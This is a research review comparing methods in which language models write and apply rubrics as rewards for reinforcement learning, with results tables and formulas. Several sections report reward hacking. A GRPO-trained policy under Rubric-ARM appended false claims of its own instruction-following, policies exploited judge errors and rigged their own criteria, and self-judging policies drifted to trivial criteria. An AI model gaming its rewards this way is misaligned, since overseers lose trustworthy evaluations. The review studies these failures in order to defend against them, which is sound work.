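A poor rubric lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy to about chance. The gap between good and poor rubrics is partly due to how GPT-5 rated them, because its ratings took into account whether a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. Still, the judges clearly responded to the rubrics' content, and an average rubric from an untrained writer hardly helped them.

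C2, published in April 2026, trains the writer to produce helpful rubrics and the judge to recognize misleading ones. It needs only preference labels, because it classifies each rubric by its effect on the untrained model's judgment. Let $l$ be the correct choice and $\bar{l}$ the wrong one. The margin under rubric $r$ is

$$m(r) = \log p(l \mid r) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid r),$$

and $m_\emptyset$ is the margin without a rubric. A rubric is helpful if $m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset)$ and misleading if $m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a 60% chance without a rubric, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful (1.39), one that lowers it to 30% is misleading (−0.85), and one that lowers it to 55% is neither (0.20).

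The method samples 16 rubrics for each pair and keeps the most helpful and the most misleading. It trains the writer on these with DPO and the judge with GRPO, using separate rewards for choosing the right answer and for correctly labeling the rubric as helpful or misleading. In use, the judge ignores any rubric it labels misleading and judges the pair again without one.

With Qwen3-8B, C2 averaged 78.5% on four preference benchmarks, while a judge trained on the same labels without rubrics averaged 74.7%. C2 was also much less sensitive to poor rubrics. When their share rose from 10% to 90%, its accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, while the ordinary judge's fell from 73% to 52%.

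Removing one component at a time shows where the gain comes from. These are averages over three benchmarks:

| Version | Qwen3-8B | Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.5% | 64.5% |
| Untrained writer, critical judge | 82.0% | 63.3% |
| Trained writer, ordinary judge | 81.2% | 62.7% |
| No misleading rubrics in training | 80.7% | 60.9% |

The critical judge helped more than the trained writer for both models, but only by 0.6 to 0.8 points. The ordinary judge had also never seen a rubric in training, so the comparison reflects practice with rubrics as well as the ability to reject them. Examples of bad rubrics made a bigger difference than either component.

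Letting the judge reject criteria protects against a bad writer, which is different from protecting against a policy. C2 would label a sound rubric misleading if the model happened to misapply it. When the judge rejects a rubric, it falls back on an overall impression, which persuasive text can influence most. The judge sees both answers when deciding whether to trust the rubric, so a policy might learn to write answers that make the judge reject a rubric that would count against them. Kawabata and Sugawara trained policies only with DPO on a fixed set of 20,000 pairs, which gives a policy little opportunity to discover this.

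### One model in both roles

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model, separate from the policy, that both writes the criteria and applies them. In the DeepSeek team's method, self-principled critique tuning, this model reads a prompt with one or more answers, writes principles for judging them, critiques each answer and gives scores from 1 to 10. When there are several answers, the model's whole output earns +1 if the best answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise.

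The principles earn no reward of their own, so the scores need not depend on them. A model that has worked out the winner some other way can write principles to fit without affecting its reward. The team saw a sign of this while preparing the training data. For some difficult examples, they told the model which answer was best and asked it to produce the judgment. It then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

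The principles seem to help somewhat. Without them, the trained model's average on preference benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5. In an earlier test, an untrained Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% on hard chat questions without principles, 64.0% with its own, and 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o that had already led to correct scores. The team also trained a second model to filter out poor judgments. Combining 32 judgments per pair gave an average of 71.0 without the filter and 72.8 with it. They left using this reward model in online reinforcement learning to future work.

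*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model for both roles but rewards each role separately. The model first writes criteria from the prompt alone, then scores each answer against them. The reward for a set of criteria is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer outscores the rejected one. This share is averaged over several evaluations to reduce the effect of any one lucky judgment.

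Hiding the answers from the writer limits what it can learn about the judge's biases. A writer that sees only the prompt can still exploit a general bias, for example by asking for "depth" because the judge associates depth with length and the labels favor long answers. A writer that sees both answers, as in C2 and self-principled critique tuning, can also tailor the criteria to the answer it predicts will win, so the rubric encodes the writer's own verdict. Shared criteria are fairer within a GRPO group too, since the judge applies the same standard to every answer. In a test by Hu and colleagues with Qwen3-Max, switching from separate criteria for each answer to shared ones raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.0% on a benchmark with six answers per prompt, but only from 90.3% to 90.6% on a benchmark with two.

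### From accurate rewards to trained policies

Liu and Wang ran the most informative test of robustness. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 21,600 prompts (about 540 updates) with four rewards. IFEval is another test of explicit instructions, and a model grades Arena-Hard. The last column counts how many answers to IFEval's 541 prompts end by explicitly claiming to have followed the instructions.

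| Reward | Preference accuracy | IFEval (strict) | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Claims of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 72.1 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 1 |
| Rubric-RM | 63.9 | 75.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 66.3 | 63.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 56 |
| ReVeR, before writer training | 68.1 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 2 |
| ReVeR, after writer training | 69.1 | 76.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 2 |

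Rubric-ARM was more accurate than Rubric-RM on fixed pairs, but the policy trained with it followed instructions less often than the starting policy, and its answers contained far more claims about their own quality. The trained policy failed 63% of MulDimIF's constraints on capitalization, compared with 4% for the starting policy. The answers themselves were mostly sound, but the extra text around them broke the rules. Under IFEval's looser scoring, which also tests an answer without its first line, last line or text emphasis, the trained policy scored 12 points higher and slightly exceeded the starting policy.

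Liu and Wang call the pattern consistent with reward hacking, and it resembles the self-praise that Meta's researchers saw in *AdvancedIF*. The policy is most likely exploiting judge error, because Rubric-ARM's judge can check a claim of compliance only by reading the answer. In one example, Rubric-ARM's judge and ReVeR's judge both had to check that the letter *p* appeared at least 15 times. ReVeR's judge ran a program and counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other. Rubric-ARM's judge preferred the answer with 13 in all six attempts. The criteria can also be wrong. When a user asked what savings "120000 for 30 year" would give, without an interest rate, Rubric-ARM's rubric required the answer to multiply the numbers instead of asking for the missing information.

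The two systems differ in both parts, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Re-scoring the same answers with the claims of compliance deleted would show how much of the reward came from those claims.

In Xu and colleagues' own GRPO run with Rubric-ARM, the same starting policy improved on every reported measure, including strict IFEval, which rose from 72.5 to 76.2. Liu and Wang also co-wrote Rubric-ARM, so their worse result probably doesn't come from unfamiliarity with the method. Training data, settings or chance could explain the difference, and one run of each kind is too few to show how often the failure occurs. The failure did not appear with DPO, where Rubric-ARM's policy scored 73.9 on strict IFEval. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so training can't keep reinforcing a trick as the policy uses it more.

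The failure would also have been easy to miss, because the policy that hacked Rubric-ARM had the highest Arena-Hard score and still led the next-best GRPO policy by a point after a correction for style. Hu and colleagues tested *CE-RM* as a reward for 250 GRPO steps and raised Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard score from 66.5 to 77.6. Since they relied on Arena-Hard alone, this large gain doesn't rule out the same kind of exploitation.

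| Design | What anchors the training | What the writer can learn about the judge | Test on a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeR | Preference labels, after imitating a larger model | Which criteria make one frozen judge separate two answers | About 540 GRPO steps, with checks by program |
| ARGO | A reward model's preferences | Which wording makes one frozen judge agree with that model | None |
| Rubric-ARM | Preference labels, for both parts | The habits of a judge that also adapts to the writer | GRPO, with gains in one study and apparent hacking in another |
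| C2 | Preference labels and each rubric's effect on the untrained model | Which criteria sway that model, with both answers in view | DPO only |
| Self-principled critique tuning | Whether the best answer scores highest | No separation, since one model does both jobs with the answers in view | None |
| CE-RM | Preference labels, with a separate reward for criteria | One model does both jobs, but writes the criteria before seeing the answers | 250 GRPO steps, graded only by a model |

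Preference accuracy can also understate how useful a judge is for training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a checklist-based judge trained better policies than specialized reward models that scored higher on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs.

If a developer can train only one part, the judge is the better choice. It contributed slightly more in C2, and the self-certification that appeared under Rubric-ARM did not appear in the longest policy test, where the judge could run programs. Further preference training made ReVeR's writer one point more accurate, but the writer dropped many explicit requirements. Training a writer on preferences therefore also requires a way to preserve the rules that both answers in a pair already obey, such as a reward for matching expert criteria or a fixed list of requirements that the writer can't remove.

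## Should the criteria change while the policy is learning?

A criteria writer that finishes training before the policy starts can't respond to habits the policy picks up later. If its criteria also never change, the policy can keep exploiting the same weakness. For example, if the policy learns that a bulleted summary at the top of an answer satisfies "The answer is well organized", it is rewarded for that shortcut at every later step. The shortcut also works on almost every prompt, because generated rubrics repeat such generic criteria across prompts.

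Fixed criteria also become less useful as the policy improves. Once all the answers in a group meet a criterion, that criterion no longer affects the GRPO update. It still penalizes any later answer that fails it, but it can't help the policy improve further.

A developer can change which criteria count at each step, or have a writer produce new ones. The writer usually reads the policy's own answers first, so the policy can influence the standard it has to meet.

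### Scoring a random part of each rubric

In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang and colleagues leave every rubric's text unchanged but score only a random subset of its criteria at each training step. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, also graded the policies on questions and criteria from outside the training data. These came from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA, a set of research questions with their own rubrics, for science.

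Without dropout, the 8B medical policy showed the divergence described earlier. Its score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

With dropout, the reward becomes

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k},$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. All 16 answers to a prompt share the same draw. Without a shared draw, luck would decide much of the reward. An answer that meets three of six equally weighted criteria could score 0 or 1 when only three of them count, so two identical answers could get opposite rewards.

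Dropout doesn't change which answers lead their group on average, but it makes some leads less reliable. Let $\delta_k$ be an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict, and let $f$ be the share of criteria dropped. Before normalization, the answer's lead $u$ has

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k, \qquad \text{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

Suppose one answer leads by 3 points because of a single criterion with weight 6, and another has the same lead because of six criteria with weight 1 each (with $\delta_k = 0.5$ throughout). If half of the criteria are missing at each step, both lead by 1.5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first answer and only about 0.6 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns an erratic reward, so the policy may learn it more slowly. Yang and colleagues offer this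 as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

A template that satisfies many criteria at once would still earn a steady reward. Near-duplicate criteria make this more likely. One of the medical rubrics, about an elbow injury common in toddlers, has three criteria on how rare the injury becomes after age 5. If each drops out independently half the time, all three are missing at only one step in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested block dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, so the whole requirement disappears about half the time.

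The table gives Sonnet's average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600), without blocks:

| Domain | Policy | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

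Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The 8B science policy lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout.

The medical gains are also uncertain. Nearly every setting had a single run, but Yang and colleagues ran the 4B medical policy twice with half of the criteria missing. It scored 26.2 the first time, three points above the baseline, and 23.1 the second time, slightly below it. Block dropout beat independent dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain is measured against the weaker of those two runs. Neither of the two block runs scored higher than the stronger one. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

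Dropout seems to help mostly because the policy exploits fewer of the judge's errors. At step 600 in science, GPT-4o-mini credited the 8B policies with nearly the same share of criteria with dropout (88%) as without it (90%), but Sonnet confirmed 53% with dropout and 46% without it.

Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. Its late medical score was 27.0, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. They suggest that answers may differ on a criterion because the policy has started to game it in some of them. This is one run of a modified version of POW3R, but the concern also applies to several methods for rewriting criteria, which favor criteria that separate the answers.

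### Writing new criteria from the policy's answers

Dropout can't penalize a fault that the original rubric doesn't mention. OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, tries to catch such faults as they appear. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers and turns the differences into extra criteria. Each pair has one answer from the current policy and one from either the untrained policy or the policy at the previous step. After o3-mini removes duplicates, about eight new criteria join the human-written ones for that update.

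The new criteria improved results by up to 8% over human-written rubrics alone on benchmarks including GPQA and Arena-Hard. The team also tested the policies on held-out prompts with fixed human rubrics, so the policies could not score well just by satisfying criteria drawn from their own answers.

Under its instructions, o3-mini must base every new criterion on one of the two answers and may not add any from its own knowledge. This keeps the criteria relevant to what the policy is doing. But if both answers contain the same false claim, or both omit the same warning, o3-mini has no difference to turn into a criterion.

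In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) give the criteria writer more information. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each question and writes criteria that apply throughout training. At every step, it also reads all the policy's answers, along with the documents the policy found, and proposes new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or new facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative ones penalize bad habits, such as copying passages word for word from sources, which can raise the policy's citation score.

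To limit the amount of judging, the method discards added criteria on which all the answers score the same and keeps those with the largest spread in scores. This removes stale criteria, but a criterion can also have a large spread because the judge credits a trick that only some answers use.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. The gain reflects the whole reinforcement learning stage, so it doesn't show how much the changing criteria contributed.

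A later comparison, in *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found no advantage from changing the criteria during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts and averaged each result over four random seeds. Their adaptation of DR Tulu's method scored 70.4, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics. Their adaptation of Meta Policy Optimization, which periodically revises one rubric shared by all prompts, scored 71.6, compared with 72.8 for a fixed shared rubric. Both were competitors' methods adapted to a new task, so they may not have performed as well as they could.

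RARE itself replaces a criterion only when every answer in the group earns full credit on it. All other criteria stay, including those that every answer fails, since they may describe something the policy still has to learn. The replacements can reward a new quality or the absence of a fault seen in the current answers:

| Rubric | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 72.0 |
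| Replacements that reward new qualities | 74.0 |
| Replacements of both kinds | 74.6 |
| Replacements that penalize observed faults | 75.8 |

Penalizing faults worked best, perhaps because ordinary rubrics include so few penalties. However, GPT-5.4 wrote and revised the rubrics and also graded the final scripts, so its own preferences could account for some of the gain. Tian and colleagues report that people who compared the scripts blind also favored this version.

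If a criterion is removed because every answer meets it, the policy may later start to fail it. Dropping explicit requirements, as ReVeR's writer did, carries the same risk. Tian and colleagues found that their policies still mostly met the old requirements, but making the essential ones permanent criteria, as in DR Tulu, is safer.

### A writer that learns with the policy

The writers in OnlineRubrics, DR Tulu and RARE follow a prompt and don't learn from experience. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), published in July by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, trains the writer during the policy's training. One round has five steps:

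1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. The writer reads the prompt and all eight answers, and produces yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5.
3. A frozen judge applies the criteria to those eight answers and to seven others, called anchors, whose correct ranking is known. The writer has not seen the anchors.
4. The writer earns reward for criteria that separate the eight answers and rank the anchors correctly.
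5. The researchers freeze the writer and train the policy on its criteria, then start the next round with the improved policy.

For separating the answers, the writer earns

$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, \bar{g}_k (1-\bar{g}_k)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $\bar{g}_k$ is the share of the eight answers that meet criterion $k$. A criterion that four answers meet contributes 0.25, one that seven meet contributes about 0.11, and one that all eight meet contributes nothing.

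This term can't tell a good criterion from its opposite. If four answers cite a source and four don't, "cites a source" and "cites no source" earn the same reward. The anchors supply the direction. If $S_i$ is the score of the anchor in place $i$ of the correct ranking, the writer also earns

$$R_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{i<j} \frac{\log \sigma(S_i - S_j)}{(j-i)\,2^{\,i-1}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The reward is highest when better anchors score well above worse ones, and mistakes near the top of the ranking cost the most.

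The full method averaged 58.1% preference accuracy across six test sets, compared with 56.9% without the anchors and 52.7% without the separation term. Separating answers seems to matter more than separating them in the right direction, but this may be because the measure counts ties as wrong, so a writer can raise its accuracy simply by breaking ties. On one test set, training raised accuracy from 17.8% to 51.2%, while a second measure, which gives partial credit for a nearly correct ranking, rose only from 0.894 to 0.898.

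To check that the writer had not learned criteria that work with only one judge, the researchers swapped the judge and repeated the test. These are averages over the six test sets:

| Judge | Untrained 8B writer | Untrained 32B writer | Trained 8B writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.7% | 44.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.1% | 45.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.8% | 48.0% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.1% | 49.3% | 58.0% |
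| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 40.8% | 51.6% | 59.8% |

The trained criteria writer did best with every judge, including one from a different model family, so its criteria don't depend on the quirks of a single model. But the answers in this test came from existing datasets, and no policy had learned to exploit any of the judges. A test of exploitation would use a different judge to grade answers from late in a policy's training.

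Qwen3-8B trained with DynamicRubric won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, while a policy trained on fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter writer won 58.5%. The ranking was the same when GPT-4.1 replaced the original grader. Policies trained with DynamicRubric also improved in mathematics, science and coding, where answers can be checked. In a further round of training, a writer updated on the new policy's answers helped that policy more than the old writer did.

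WeChat now uses a model trained this way for AI answers in its search service, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In an online test, the model significantly increased the number of searches, the time users spent and their positive reactions, though the company keeps the figures confidential. Users may have spent more time because the answers were better or only because they were longer. The researchers leave auditing for reward hacking to future work and acknowledge that repeated optimization could amplify biases shared by the writer and judge.

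Updating the writer regularly doesn't guarantee that its criteria stay useful. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) alternated policy and writer training on a fixed schedule. At five checkpoints, every answer received the same reward in between 27% and 44% of groups, with the highest share at the last checkpoint. Either the criteria failed to separate different answers or the answers had become alike, and new criteria help only in the first case. According to them, *EvoRubrics* updates its writer more often, at every training step, but also on a schedule that doesn't depend on how informative the rewards are.

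### A critic whose objections are checked

DynamicRubric relies on a language model to decide whether each criterion holds. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a validator outside the training loop. The writer, called the critic, reads one answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it. The validator then checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0; otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

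The idea follows from requiring an answer to meet every possible criterion. Such an answer passes exactly when it passes the criterion it is most likely to fail, so the training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s, a, c)\big],$$

where $s$ is the prompt, $a$ the policy's answer, $c$ the critic's criterion, and $R$ is 1 if the validator finds that the answer meets it. A perfect critic would make one check as good as checking everything.

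The team first tested this on short biographies. The critic picked a claim, and the validator checked it against Wikipedia. With Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the policy's claims were correct at the end, compared with 86.7% for a method that checks every claim. RLAC needed about 77,000 checks, and the other method needed 439,000.

Experiments with a 4-billion-parameter policy show which parts matter:

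| Version | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator replaced by random labels | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With random labels, the policy got slightly worse, so an adapting critic doesn't help without reliable verdicts. With the frozen critic, the policy had the highest share of correct claims, but only because it made fewer claims, and it ended with fewer correct facts than the untrained policy. With the trained critic, the number of correct facts rose and errors fell by more than half.

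The policy also learned to avoid the frozen critic's objections. The validator eventually rejected about 81% of them, compared with about 60% of the trained critic's. In programming, where the critic proposes a test that the code might fail, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors dropped from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

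These are the clearest results in favor of changing the criteria during training, since the two versions differ only in whether the critic learns. But they come from tasks where Wikipedia or a program can be used to settle a dispute, and no such validator exists for whether medical advice is appropriate. The critic in the biography game also can't object to a missing claim, only to a false one, which leaves a gap in the criteria.

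### How a policy can influence its own standard

A criteria writer that reads the policy's answers can notice new faults, but those answers also affect the criteria it writes. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg, 2020) studies this problem for an agent that learns its reward function while it acts, and defines two properties that such a learning process should have.

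Let $h$ be the record of everything that has happened, and let $\rho(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the process then assigns to each possible reward function $R$. The learned reward is the average $\bar{R}(h) = \sum_R \rho(R \mid h)\,R$. The process is unriggable if no way of acting can change what it will learn on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\bar{R}(h)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[\bar{R}(h)\big] \quad \text{for all policies } \pi, \pi'.$$

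It is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, which the agent can discover but not alter:

$$\rho(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(\mu \mid h)\,\eta(R \mid \mu).$$

Here $\eta$ is a fixed rule that connects facts to rewards. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

For example, suppose a policy can answer a medical question in two ways, by giving a definite figure or by explaining why the evidence is uncertain. The writer then adds one criterion, which rewards either figures or explanations of uncertainty. There is a 50% chance that good trials exist to support a figure. Three writers might choose as follows:

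| Writer's rule | After definite figures | After explanations of uncertainty | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward whatever the answers do | Rewards figures | Rewards explanations | Yes | Yes |
| Reward figures only if trials exist | Rewards figures 50% of the time | Rewards figures 50% of the time | No | No |
| Same rule after figures, the reverse after explanations | Rewards figures 50% of the time | Rewards figures 50% of the time | No | Yes |

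Suppose the policy can meet the criterion for figures 95% of the time and the one for explanations 60% of the time. Under the "whatever the answers do" rule, it then earns more reward by habitually giving definite figures, regardless of what the evidence supports. The rule based on trials removes that incentive. The reversing rule gives the same average, but the policy's behavior still determines which criterion applies to the same evidence.

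Armstrong and colleagues' agent plans ahead and may steer the process on purpose. Under GRPO, the effect can arise without such planning, but it is limited because all the answers in a group normally share a rubric. If a new criterion credits every answer, the extra reward cancels out. The danger is a criterion that credits only some of them, because the writer's choice of criterion then determines which habit spreads. Suppose four answers tie under the old rubric, and one of them ends with a summary. If the writer adds the criterion "Ends with a summary", that answer gets an advantage of about +1.7. If the writer instead penalizes the summary as repetition, the same answer gets about −1.7.

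DR Tulu's writer gets real facts from the policy's searches, which makes it closer to the rule based on trials. But the policy chooses what to search for. If it finds only favorable studies and the writer adds criteria that reward citing them, those criteria reward one-sided searching.

The designs limit the policy's influence on the criteria in different ways. OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu keep their original criteria throughout. DynamicRubric tests new criteria on anchors that the policy didn't write, and prompts the writer to turn details it notices into broader qualities instead of copying them. RLAC rewards the critic only for faults that the validator confirms. The policy can still influence the criteria in all of these designs, since the same prompt can lead to different criteria when the policy answers differently.

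### What should the writer be allowed to see?

The simplest protection is to write the criteria without seeing the policy's answers. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) recommends this based on experience with agents that shop or fill in forms on websites. When one model call both wrote the rubric and scored the agent, the model wrote criteria that suited what the agent had done. The paper's system therefore writes the rubric from the task alone and scores the agent separately.

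Rosset and colleagues' system agreed with human labels much better than two earlier systems. On one dataset, it passed 1% of the attempts that people had marked as failures, while the earlier systems passed 22% and 45%. Several design choices contributed to this, and Rosset and colleagues give no separate figure for hiding the agent's behavior. They also studied a single call that both wrote and applied the criteria, so their experience doesn't show that a separate writer would tailor its criteria to the agent's behavior as much.

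Even their system later takes into account what happened. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones when organic are unavailable, the shop's stock determines which criterion applies. The stock is a fact about the environment, so using it doesn't let the agent choose its own standard. A separate check looks for harmful extras, such as a warranty nobody requested, because a rubric can't list every possible mistake in advance.

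Hiding the policy's current answers from the criteria writer doesn't fully remove the policy's influence if the writer trains on older ones. In Chen and colleagues' method, the writer produces criteria from the prompt alone, but it is trained on pairs of answers that the policy wrote earlier. It is rewarded for widening the score gap between the two answers in favor of the one that the old rubric scored higher. The method picks pairs from groups whose answers the old rubric scored almost equally, so which answer scored higher may be close to arbitrary.

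| Design | What the writer sees | How its criteria can change | Outside reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Not applicable, since the text is fixed | A random subset counts at each step | Original rubric |
| OnlineRubrics | Pairs of answers | New criteria at each step | Human-written criteria |
| DR Tulu | All answers and retrieved documents | Additions, which the method later filters | Criteria written before training |
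| DynamicRubric | All answers | The writer trains between rounds of policy training | Ranked anchors |
| RLAC | One answer | The critic trains with the policy | Wikipedia or program tests |
| Chen and colleagues | Only the prompt | The writer trains on the policy's earlier answers | None beyond the frozen judge |

For open-ended tasks, a sensible compromise is to write the essential requirements from the task alone and keep them throughout training, while a writer that reads the policy's answers adds penalties for new faults. Before a penalty takes effect, a developer can test it on good answers that the policy didn't write. The penalty can still be wrong, but the policy can't use it to remove a requirement.

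No study of rubric training appears to have measured how much a policy shifts its criteria towards its own habits. In RLAC, a policy trained against a frozen critic learned to escape a fixed set of objections, which is a different effect. In DynamicRubric, GPT-4.1 compared rubrics from before and after the rubric writer was trained, and judged the later ones more responsive to the answers in 67.5% of comparisons. DynamicRubric counts this as an improvement, and it may be one, but a writer whose rubrics favoured the policy's habits could also score well on this comparison.

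Researchers could measure the policy's influence on the criteria directly by giving the same criteria writer two sets of answers to the same prompts, one with a planted habit such as self-praise. They would then count how often the new criteria reward that habit in each case. Repeating the test with answers from early and late in training would show whether the policy's influence grows.

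## What happens when the policy writes or applies its own criteria?

A separate model that writes the criteria can pick up the policy's habits only from the answers it reads or trains on. When the policy writes or applies its own criteria, the influence is more direct, because an update meant to improve its answers also changes the weights that produce the criteria or verdicts. Developers may accept this risk to avoid running a second model, and developers of the most capable models have no stronger judge to use.

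Suppose a policy $\pi_\theta$ first writes criteria $c$ for a prompt $x$ and then an answer $y$, and a judge returns the score $S(y,c)$. If training rewards the whole output, it follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[S] = \mathbb{E}\Big[S(y,c)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c) + \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second makes criteria more likely if answers score well on them, which favors easy criteria. A developer can remove the second term by not training on the criteria's tokens. The criteria may still change, because the first term alters the weights that also produce them.

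Take the question about carbon dioxide again. In each of four attempts, the policy's answer says to bubble the gas through limewater and that the liquid turns milky. In three of them, the policy has first written four sensible criteria, and the answer misses two: naming calcium carbonate and warning that sulfur dioxide has the same effect. In the fourth, it has written only "mentions limewater" and "describes the liquid", and the answer meets both. Under GRPO, the fourth attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the easy criteria spread:

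| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with easy criteria | 1 in 4 | 4 in 4 |
| Average self-score | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Score on the four sensible criteria | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every verdict in this example is correct. By the end, all attempts earn full reward, so nothing pushes the policy to add the missing facts.

A policy that judges itself could keep the sensible criteria and get the same result by starting to accept "a white solid" as calcium carbonate. Under GRPO, this leniency does harm only if it favors some answers in a group over others.

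A developer can check whether the standard has loosened by storing some early answers and having each later version of the policy write criteria for them and grade them. The answers stay the same, so a steady rise in their scores must come from easier criteria or more lenient grading.

### Training the writer on verified outcomes

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, trained a model that splits a task into subtasks and hands each one to a fresh copy of itself. A program can check the final result, but the model invents the subtasks, so these often have no correct answer to check against. Their method, SERA, has the model write and apply a rubric for each subtask:

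1. The parent copy writes a weighted rubric before the child copy starts, and nobody can change it afterwards.
2. The child attempts the subtask. Another call to the same model scores the attempt on the rubric, and this score is the child's reward.
3. In separate updates, the method runs the same subtask several times from the same starting point, and a program or an outside judge labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
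4. The rubric earns more reward if it scores the successes above the failures.

For each pair of a success and a failure, the rubric's loss is

$$\max(0,\; \delta - s_{\text{success}} + s_{\text{failure}}),$$

where $s$ is the score under the rubric and $\delta$ is the required margin. With a margin of 0.2, a rubric that gives the success 0.9 and the failure 0.4 has no loss. An easy rubric that gives both 1.0 has a loss of 0.2, so the writer gains nothing by making the criteria trivial. Lyu and colleagues chose this objective because training the rubrics on the task reward would let the writer and solver adapt to each other, raising the scores without better work.

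The SERA experiments used a 4-billion-parameter policy in two text-based environments, one about crafting items and one about coordinating several agents. The table gives the share of tasks the policy completed, averaged over three runs. It leaves out a further reward for choosing good subtasks.

| Reward for subtasks | Crafting | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure, from a program or outside judge | 68.9% | 51.9% |
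| Self-scores, untrained rubrics | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Self-scores, rubrics trained on outcomes | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| As above, plus a reward for spreading the scores | 65.8% | – |

Programs checked the completed tasks, so inflated self-scores can't explain the gains. The trained rubrics also did slightly better in crafting than rubrics that a much larger outside model wrote and applied (73.1%), but the difference is within the noise.

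The label-free reward in the last row rewards a rubric for giving different attempts different scores. Training with it left the policy performing worse than the version with untrained rubrics. A rubric can spread scores widely while ranking failures above successes. DynamicRubric used a similar term with good results, but its rubric writer had separate weights. No experiment shows whether sharing weights explains the different results.

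SERA's results support training rubrics on outcomes, but they don't confirm the danger that motivated the design, because no run trained the rubrics on the task reward. In the coordination environment, a language model also produced the "verified" outcomes of subtasks, so training could carry its mistakes into the rubrics.

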